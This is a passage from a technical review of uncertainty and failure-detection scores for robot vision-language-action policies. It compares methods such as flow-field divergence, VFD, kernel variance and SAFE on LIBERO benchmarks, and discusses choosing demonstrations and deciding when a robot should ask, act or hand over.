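A score based on one policy can respond strongly to distribution shift. Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty*, measure how π0.5's velocity field behaves around a single, partly finished action chunk. If nearby chunks are converging on the same final action, the score is low. If they could still end up far apart, it is high. For an ideal flow-matching field, the covariance of the final chunk a, given the unfinished chunk x at time t, is

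Cov(a | x, t) = [(1 − t)² / t] · [I + (1 − t) · ∂u/∂x]

and the score is the sum of the variances on its diagonal. That sum depends on the divergence of the velocity field, which is the sum of the diagonal entries of ∂u/∂x.

The toy policy that passes an obstacle on the left (−1) or the right (+1) shows how this differs from redrawing z. Putting its velocity into the formula gives a variance of

1 − tanh²(t·x / (1 − t)²)

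At t = 0.5 and x = 0.5, the variance is 0.42, because the sampler could still turn left. By t = 0.9, with x near 0.9, it is nearly 0. The variance across fresh draws of z would be 1 throughout. Late in sampling, the divergence score therefore excludes variance from a harmless choice that the policy has already made.

This also seems to happen in practice. In one LIBERO-10 task, the robot must put two moka pots on a stove and can start with either one. The entropy of sampled action chunks was much higher for this task than for other LIBERO-10 tasks, while the divergence score was only slightly higher.

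Ben-Ami and colleagues moved the objects in LIBERO's object suite by increasing amounts. The success rate fell from 99.6% with no shift to 89.8%, 54.7%, 34.0% and 10.2%. The mean divergence score rose with each increase, at every point in the sampling process they used. The rise was clearest at t = 0.5, when the unfinished chunk contains less information about the final action and the velocity depends more on the observation.

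A score that uses only one set of weights can rise when the robot leaves its training data. But a policy's ideal velocity field depends only on that policy's action distribution, so two policies that are certain of opposite actions would both have scores near 0 late in sampling. The rise reflects how this policy extrapolates under this shift.

A rise in a score's mean does not show that the score can pick out individual failures, and Ben-Ami and colleagues report no AUROC. Suppose a score depended only on how far the objects had moved. Its AUROC would be 0.5 within each of the five conditions, but 0.88 if we pooled equal numbers of runs from all five, because longer moves cause more failures. Lee and Har avoid most of this problem by calculating a separate AUROC for each suite and type of shift. For moved objects in the object suite, sampling variance had an AUROC of 0.484, which shows that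 separating failures from successes can be much harder within one condition.

### Learning from labelled failures

An engineer who only wants to catch failures can train a detector directly, without dividing uncertainty into parts. *SAFE* passes the features from a VLA's last layer at each decision through a small network that outputs a failure score. Training raises the score in runs labelled as failures and lowers it in runs labelled as successes. The idea came from plots of the features of π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs discrete tokens. When the robot failed, the model's features tended to move into the same region, even in different tasks.

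The test of the SAFE detector used three VLAs on LIBERO-10 and a π0 model in the SimplerEnv simulator, and held out some tasks from the detector's training. On these held-out tasks, the two versions of SAFE had mean AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.77, compared with 0.71 for the variance of ten sampled action chunks. For π0 on LIBERO, however, sampling variance scored slightly higher, at 0.75 against 0.73 for the better version of SAFE.

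The LIBERO policies were trained on that benchmark, so "held-out" there means new to the detector but not necessarily to the robot. LIBERO is therefore a weaker test of distribution shift than LIBERO-PRO. SAFE also needs examples of failure, so Römer and colleagues left it out of their comparison.

### From predicting failure to measuring ignorance

The best failure detector in these results is not necessarily the best measure of model uncertainty. In an earlier example, the plausible models agreed in every scene, but a sampling score still predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.73 because the policy sometimes switched sides halfway past an obstacle.

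PFD could succeed for a similar reason. Its score largely reflects how sensitive the action is to the policy's weights, and that sensitivity might rise whenever a task demands precision, such as when the gripper closes on a thin handle. Robots fail more often then, even with plenty of demonstrations. PFD would then predict failures well by detecting difficulty, without measuring what the training data left undetermined.

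A perfect measure of model uncertainty could be a mediocre failure detector. Suppose half of a robot's runs are in familiar scenes, where it drops the object 20% of the time because of unpredictable contact. The other half are in scenes that the demonstrations didn't cover, where it fails 60% of the time. A score that identified the unfamiliar scenes perfectly would be high in 75% of the failures and 33% of the successes, for an AUROC of 0.71. It would miss the remaining failures because they were caused by unpredictable contact rather than missing data.

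An engineer who had only these AUROCs would slightly prefer the sampling score that contained no information about model uncertainty (0.73) to the perfect measure of it (0.71). Lee and Har's comparison is better evidence because it tested PFD and sampling variance on the same runs. It shows that the response to weight changes contains information about failure that the variance of the samples lacks. This would be expected if PFD partly measured model uncertainty, but sensitivity to difficult moments could also explain it.

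### What a cleaner test would vary

A more decisive experiment would vary the training data, the demonstrators' behaviour and the difficulty of the task separately. For example, researchers could train policies to carry a cup past an obstacle and compare the scores in the same test scenes. The table shows how two ideal scores should respond.

| Change | Measure of model uncertainty | Sampling variability | Failure rate |
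|---|---|---|---|
| Add demonstrations of the test scenes | Falls | Approaches the demonstrators' own variation | Probably falls |
| Demonstrators use both sides of the obstacle instead of one | About the same, given enough demonstrations | Rises | About the same, if the robot does not switch sides |
| Make the cup more slippery without changing how people carry it | Same | Same | Rises |

The first two changes separate model uncertainty from variation in the demonstrations. The slippery cup shows whether a score changes with physical difficulty. The researchers would have to compare the scores before the cup slips, because a dropped cup creates a new situation.

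The comparison should also use all four combinations of source and formula, giving each the same number of action chunks and the same labelled runs for tuning. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole tasks, because ten tasks with 50 runs each provide less independent evidence than 500 tasks.

Run length also needs to be controlled for. Each run's score in these AUROCs is its highest reading, and failed runs often continue until time runs out, which gives them more chances to produce a high one. On Lee and Har's real arm, a run could last up to 35 decisions. Suppose a failed run lasted all 35 and a successful one ended after 20. If the readings were independent noise from the same distribution, the highest of the 55 would come from the failed run 64% of the time (35/55), so a meaningless score would have an AUROC of 0.64. This affects all the methods, so it does not explain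 why PFD beat sampling variance, but it can inflate each method's AUROC. Comparing runs over the same number of decisions would remove the effect.

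## Whether the scores track missing training data

A measure of model uncertainty should be high where demonstrations are missing and fall when they are added. A failure detector's AUROC does not test this, because robots also fail for reasons that more demonstrations would not fix. Experiments that control which tasks have demonstrations come closer to testing it.

### Uncertain tasks and failed tasks

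In the June 2026 version of their paper on flow-based VLAs, Römer and colleagues trained SmolVLA on 30 tasks from LIBERO's other suites and on three of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks, so the policy started with no demonstrations of the other seven. Over 15 rounds, they added five randomly chosen LIBERO-10 demonstrations per round and fine-tuned the policy.

A rank correlation measures how closely each task's average uncertainty, calculated before the robot moved, tracks the success rate on that task. Uncertainty should be high where success is low, so the sign is reversed to make 1 the best possible value. VFD, which compares the velocities of two trained policies, reached 0.71 on average. ACE, the entropy of one policy's sampled actions, reached 0.31. Action-L2, which compares two policies but gives each its own noise, reached 0.50.

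Keller and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same code but scored only the policies from before the first round and after the tenth. They found 0.75 for VFD and 0.43 for ACE.

The correlations are weaker for other policies. In the revised version of their paper, Römer and colleagues report correlations for VFD of 0.53 on X-VLA and 0.44 on FastWAM, a 6-billion-parameter policy that learned to predict video as well as actions. ACE's correlations were 0.14 on X-VLA and −0.29 on FastWAM, and the negative value means that FastWAM's sampled actions tended to vary more on the tasks where it succeeded. VFD was a better predictor of success than ACE on all three policies, but success is only an indirect sign of whether the training data covered a task.

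### Requesting demonstrations where uncertainty is high

If a score tracks missing data, it should also help an engineer choose what to record next. Römer and colleagues' method for this, SAVE, repeats five steps:

1. Compute the uncertainty of every candidate starting scene.
2. Average the scores within each task to get a task score U.
3. Draw a task at random, with probability proportional to U^τ.
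4. Request a demonstration from that task's most uncertain starting scene. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the round's five requests are used up.
5. Fine-tune both policies on an even mixture of old and newly requested data.

The exponent τ controls how strongly the requests favour uncertain tasks. At τ = 2.5, a task with twice the uncertainty of another is 5.7 times as likely to be drawn. The random draw prevents a few unusual scenes from using up the whole budget.

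After 75 requests, Römer and colleagues reached a success rate of 67.1% with VFD and 54.6% with random selection. VFD passed 55% after about eight rounds, while random selection had not reached that level after 15. Most of the benefit came from choosing tasks by uncertainty, which raised late-round success by 11.1 percentage points in the revised paper's test. Choosing starting scenes by uncertainty added 3.4 points.

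The most uncertain task's share of the total uncertainty also fell faster under SAVE than when tasks were drawn uniformly. This should happen if demonstrations of a task reduce that task's score, but a falling share shows only that uncertainty became more even across tasks.

On three tasks with a real robot arm, SAVE with VFD reached 47% and the best competing selection method reached 39%, each with 150 demonstrations. Römer and colleagues describe this difference between the methods as an improvement "from 39 % to 47 %". Both figures include partial credit for completed stages of a task.

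### A coverage score from one policy

VFD needs a second trained policy. Keller and colleagues instead measure how well the demonstrations cover an observation, using the embeddings (internal numerical representations) of a single policy. Their kernel-variance score takes four steps:

1. Run the trained policy on observations from its training demonstrations and record an embedding for each. When choosing demonstrations, they use only the first observation of each one.
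2. Rescale the embeddings so that a few highly variable directions do not dominate the distances between them.
3. Define the similarity of two embeddings as k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ℓ²), where ℓ sets the distance over which similarity fades. It is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. (Here z is an embedding, not generation noise.)
4. For a new embedding z, compute

u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z)

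Here Z is the set of recorded embeddings, K contains their pairwise similarities, and λ is a small constant. The result is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a model that places a probability distribution directly over functions. With no data, the variance is 1 everywhere.

With a single recorded embedding, the formula reduces to 1 − k²/(1 + λ). If λ = 0.001 and a new observation has similarity k = 0.5 to the recorded one, its score is 0.75. A hundred more copies of the old observation would leave the score at 0.75, while one demonstration at the new observation would lower it to about 0.001, much as the drawer without a handle needed its own demonstration.

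The formula does not include the actions in the demonstrations, so demonstrators who use two routes do not raise the score directly. The actions also did not affect the posterior variance of the line fitted to 25 demonstrations, which depended only on where the cups stood. The score needs no weight perturbation, but it measures uncertainty about functions in the Gaussian process, which stand in for the policies that other weights would produce.

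Keller and colleagues tested two versions. KV-CTX uses embeddings from the end of the vision-language network, and KV-DEC uses embeddings from the end of the action expert. Their correlations with task success were 0.77 and 0.75, about the same as VFD's. The table shows how they performed in SAVE, alongside GU, which measures the spread of the two trained policies' actions from shared noise.

| Selection score | Final success, Römer and colleagues (%) | Final success, Keller and colleagues (%) | New demonstrations in 75 requests | Extra GPU-minutes per round |
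|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.6 | 54.7 | 46 | 0 |
| VFD | 67.1 | 61.9 | 69 | 43.8 |
| GU | 64.0 | 64.4 | 63 | 44.6 |
| KV-CTX | Not tested | 65.7 | 75 | 1.0 |
| KV-DEC | Not tested | 61.8 | 75 | 12.0 |

(The last two columns come from Keller and colleagues.)

Three training runs per method are too few to rank the four uncertainty scores. The difference in compute is much clearer, mainly because VFD and GU require fine-tuning a second policy. After training, scoring 500 starting scenes took 0.8 minutes with KV-CTX, 8.9 with KV-DEC and 38.8 with VFD.

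The comparison is somewhat unfair to random selection. The pool included demonstrations that the policy already had, and nearly 40% of random selection's requests were for these. Part of the uncertainty scores' advantage may come from avoiding such repeats, which an engineer could do without the scores by keeping a list of the demonstrations the policy already has.

Adding a demonstration also lowers the kernel variance by construction, so the drop is not evidence that the policy has learned anything. The embeddings determine whether the variance falls in the right places. When Keller and colleagues shifted the robot's reported gripper position by 3 cm, KV-CTX could not distinguish the altered observations from ordinary ones (AUROC 0.50), while a version that used only the robot's state detected every altered observation.

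Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues also tested demonstration selection on LIBERO-10. They scored the pool of demonstrations once, selected between 25 and 250 of them, and fine-tuned SmolVLA once. CoMP-EKF helped little, but CoMP-UKF raised success by 3.5 percentage points over random selection, averaged over selection sizes and five separately trained policies. This was a larger gain than VFD achieved with two trained policies.

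BayesDiff's loss of variance lowered its gain here. With the augmented head, which adds the policy's observation embeddings to the last layer's input, the gain fell from 2.7 points with ten sampling steps to −2.9 with 50, while CoMP-UKF's stayed between 3.3 and 3.7.

### What a simple count explains

Keller and colleagues then ranked the tasks by how many demonstrations each one had. This count had a correlation of 0.82 with success, higher than any of the uncertainty scores. Before the first round, when three tasks had demonstrations and seven had none, the correlation was 0.94. The policy succeeded in 70% to 88% of runs on those three tasks and almost never on the other seven, so any score that separated the two groups would correlate strongly with success.

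How closely a score follows the count also explains most of the differences in how well the scores predict task success. Across nine scores, the correlation between the two was above 0.99 before the first round and 0.94 after the tenth. By round 10, ACE followed the count only weakly, whereas VFD's rank correlation with it was still 0.82.

This criticism weakens the claim that VFD predicts which situations a policy will handle well, but it supports the claim that VFD tracks missing demonstrations, because VFD nearly reproduced the count without access to it. A count also requires someone to label the tasks, and it doesn't account for a new kitchen or an unfamiliar mug. But the evidence only compares whole tasks, and an engineer may also need to know which starting scenes within a task lack data.

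The scores did much worse at separating failures from successes within a task. At round 10, KV-DEC had the best AUROC, at 0.61. VFD had 0.55, and the entropy-based scores were near or below chance.

Differences between tasks accounted for 27% to 37% of the variance in outcomes at that point, and reproducible differences between starts within a task accounted for another 20% to 25%. The remaining 44% was variation between repeated runs from the same start, which no score computed from the starting scene could predict. If half the starts in a task succeeded 70% of the time and the other half 30%, a score that identified the two groups perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.70. An AUROC of 0.61 is weak, but the highest achievable value may have been well below 1.

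### Handing over to a better-trained policy

Keller and colleagues also tested referral, in which a stronger policy, the supervisor, takes over the most uncertain starts. Referral comes closer to testing for missing knowledge than failure prediction does. Handing over a slippery cup doesn't improve the success rate if both policies fail with it equally often, but if the supervisor succeeds because it has seen relevant demonstrations, the improvement measures how much those demonstrations helped.

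Each method's score is its improvement over random referral, averaged over every possible share of starts referred, divided by the improvement from ranking starts by the supervisor's observed advantage. Random referral therefore scores 0, and this ideal ranking scores 1. Among the uncertainty measures, KV-DEC scored 0.51, KV-CTX 0.50, VFD 0.48 and ACE 0.29. The demonstration count scored 0.52, higher than all four. Within tasks at round 10, the best score was KV-DEC's 0.11.

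LIBERO's standard starting conditions differ little within a task, so Keller and colleagues created larger differences. They trained new policies on all ten tasks, then changed the images or instructions without changing the correct actions. The supervisor learned from the same demonstrations, but with such changes applied to about half of its training samples. Its advantage therefore came mostly from knowledge the first policy could have gained from more varied data.

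When the wrist camera went black, the supervisor succeeded in 50% of runs and the first policy in none. With strongly paraphrased instructions, the supervisor succeeded in 58% and the first policy in 13%. Many other changes did little harm. When something hid most of the target object, the supervisor did 9 points worse.

Within-task referral scores rose to 0.46 for KV-DEC and 0.40 for both KV-CTX and VFD. AUROCs for failure were between 0.75 and 0.79. These scores can therefore be used to detect gaps within a task when the gaps are large and visible in the input. The researchers chose the changes deliberately and trained the supervisor on the same kinds of changes, so performance on other gaps could be worse. They also left ACE out of this comparison, so we can't tell from it whether redrawing z would have worked as well.

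### Vague instructions: ignorance or ambiguity?

When Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues gave π0.5 vaguer instructions for the same scenes, its uncertainty scores rose only with the augmented head. The test used ten tabletop tasks in RoboLab, a simulator with realistic images. (The one score that did not rise, DECU, was already at its maximum.)

The researchers interpret the rise as a response to ambiguity, but ambiguity alone should not raise a measure of model uncertainty. If the demonstrations had shown that people mean either mug equally often, all plausible policies would give each mug equal probability.

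The rise could instead reflect unfamiliar wording. The researchers fitted the posterior to successful runs with the *specific* instructions, mixed with data from π0.5's training. For a last layer trained on squared error, the posterior variance at features ψ is proportional to

ψᵀ(Σ_i ψ_iψ_iᵀ + cI)⁻¹ψ

where the ψ_i are the features in the fitting data and c depends on the prior. Like the kernel variance, this depends on which features the data contained and not on which actions went with them. The augmented head adds the instruction's embedding to those features, so a new sentence can raise the variance even if its meaning is perfectly clear.

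Wording alone can have this effect. Keller and colleagues paraphrased each instruction without changing its meaning, yet VFD separated the paraphrases from the originals with an AUROC of 0.95, and both kernel scores did so almost perfectly. The supervisor's higher success rate on paraphrases suggests that more varied training data reduces this uncertainty.

An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by varying the wording of the instruction and the number of objects that fit it. The table shows the expected results for a robot that must put away a mug, assuming that demonstrators chose each mug equally often when two fit a familiar instruction.

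| Instruction | Mugs that fit | Measure of model uncertainty | Sampling variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | One | Low | Low |
| Familiar | Two | Low | High |
| Unfamiliar | One | High, if plausible policies interpret it differently | Depends on how the policy extrapolates |
| Unfamiliar | Two | High, if plausible policies interpret it differently | Depends on how the policy extrapolates |

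CoMP's score would be responding to ambiguity if it rose when a second mug appeared under a familiar instruction, and to unfamiliarity if it rose for an unfamiliar instruction with only one possible mug. Adding demonstrations with the vague instruction and refitting the posterior should then shrink any uncertainty that came from missing data, but the split between the two mugs should remain.

### Choosing a response

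The two explanations call for different responses. A clarifying question can settle which mug the user means, but won't teach the robot how to open an unfamiliar drawer. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, built a system that chooses between acting, asking and learning:

1. Sample ten possible action sequences from the policy.
2. Use a network trained to predict future images to work out what each sequence would do, and have a vision-language model describe the results in words.
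3. Ask a vision-language model how likely each described result is to be what the user wants, with "none of the above" as an extra option.
4. Keep every option above a threshold set by conformal prediction.

If one action remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the user a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to correct its motion and learns from the correction.

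Yuan and colleagues compared their method with EnsembleDAgger, which requests a correction whenever an ensemble disagrees strongly. When a real robot had to put a cup in one of two bins, their method needed human input for an average of 6% of the steps in a run, compared with 16% for EnsembleDAgger. After learning from the corrections, it succeeded in 80% of the trials with ambiguous instructions, compared with 50% for EnsembleDAgger. There were only 20 such trials per method, and a question counted as a single step however long the user took to answer. Their system also used an image predictor and a vision-language model, so the result does not show that ensemble disagreement is a poor measure of ignorance.

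This system's robot uses the sampled actions as a list of things it could do, rather than treating their spread as an amount of uncertainty. This matters because model uncertainty and sampling variability together are not enough to choose a response. The table assumes ideal measures of both.

| Situation | Model uncertainty | Sampling variability | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar drawer | High | High or low | Stop or hand over, then record demonstrations of that drawer |
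| Familiar instruction that fits two mugs | Low | High | Ask which mug |
| Mug hidden behind a box | Low | High | Add a camera, or move and look |
| Obstacle with a safe route on each side | Low | High | Pick one route and keep to it |

Neither measure distinguishes the last three situations. To tell them apart, the robot has to consider what each sampled action would achieve. Both routes around the obstacle succeed, so asking the user or getting another camera view would only waste time. The robot only has to avoid switching between routes, for instance by preferring new action chunks that continue its current motion. With the hidden mug, the right action depends on something another view would reveal, and with the two mugs, it depends on what the user wants.
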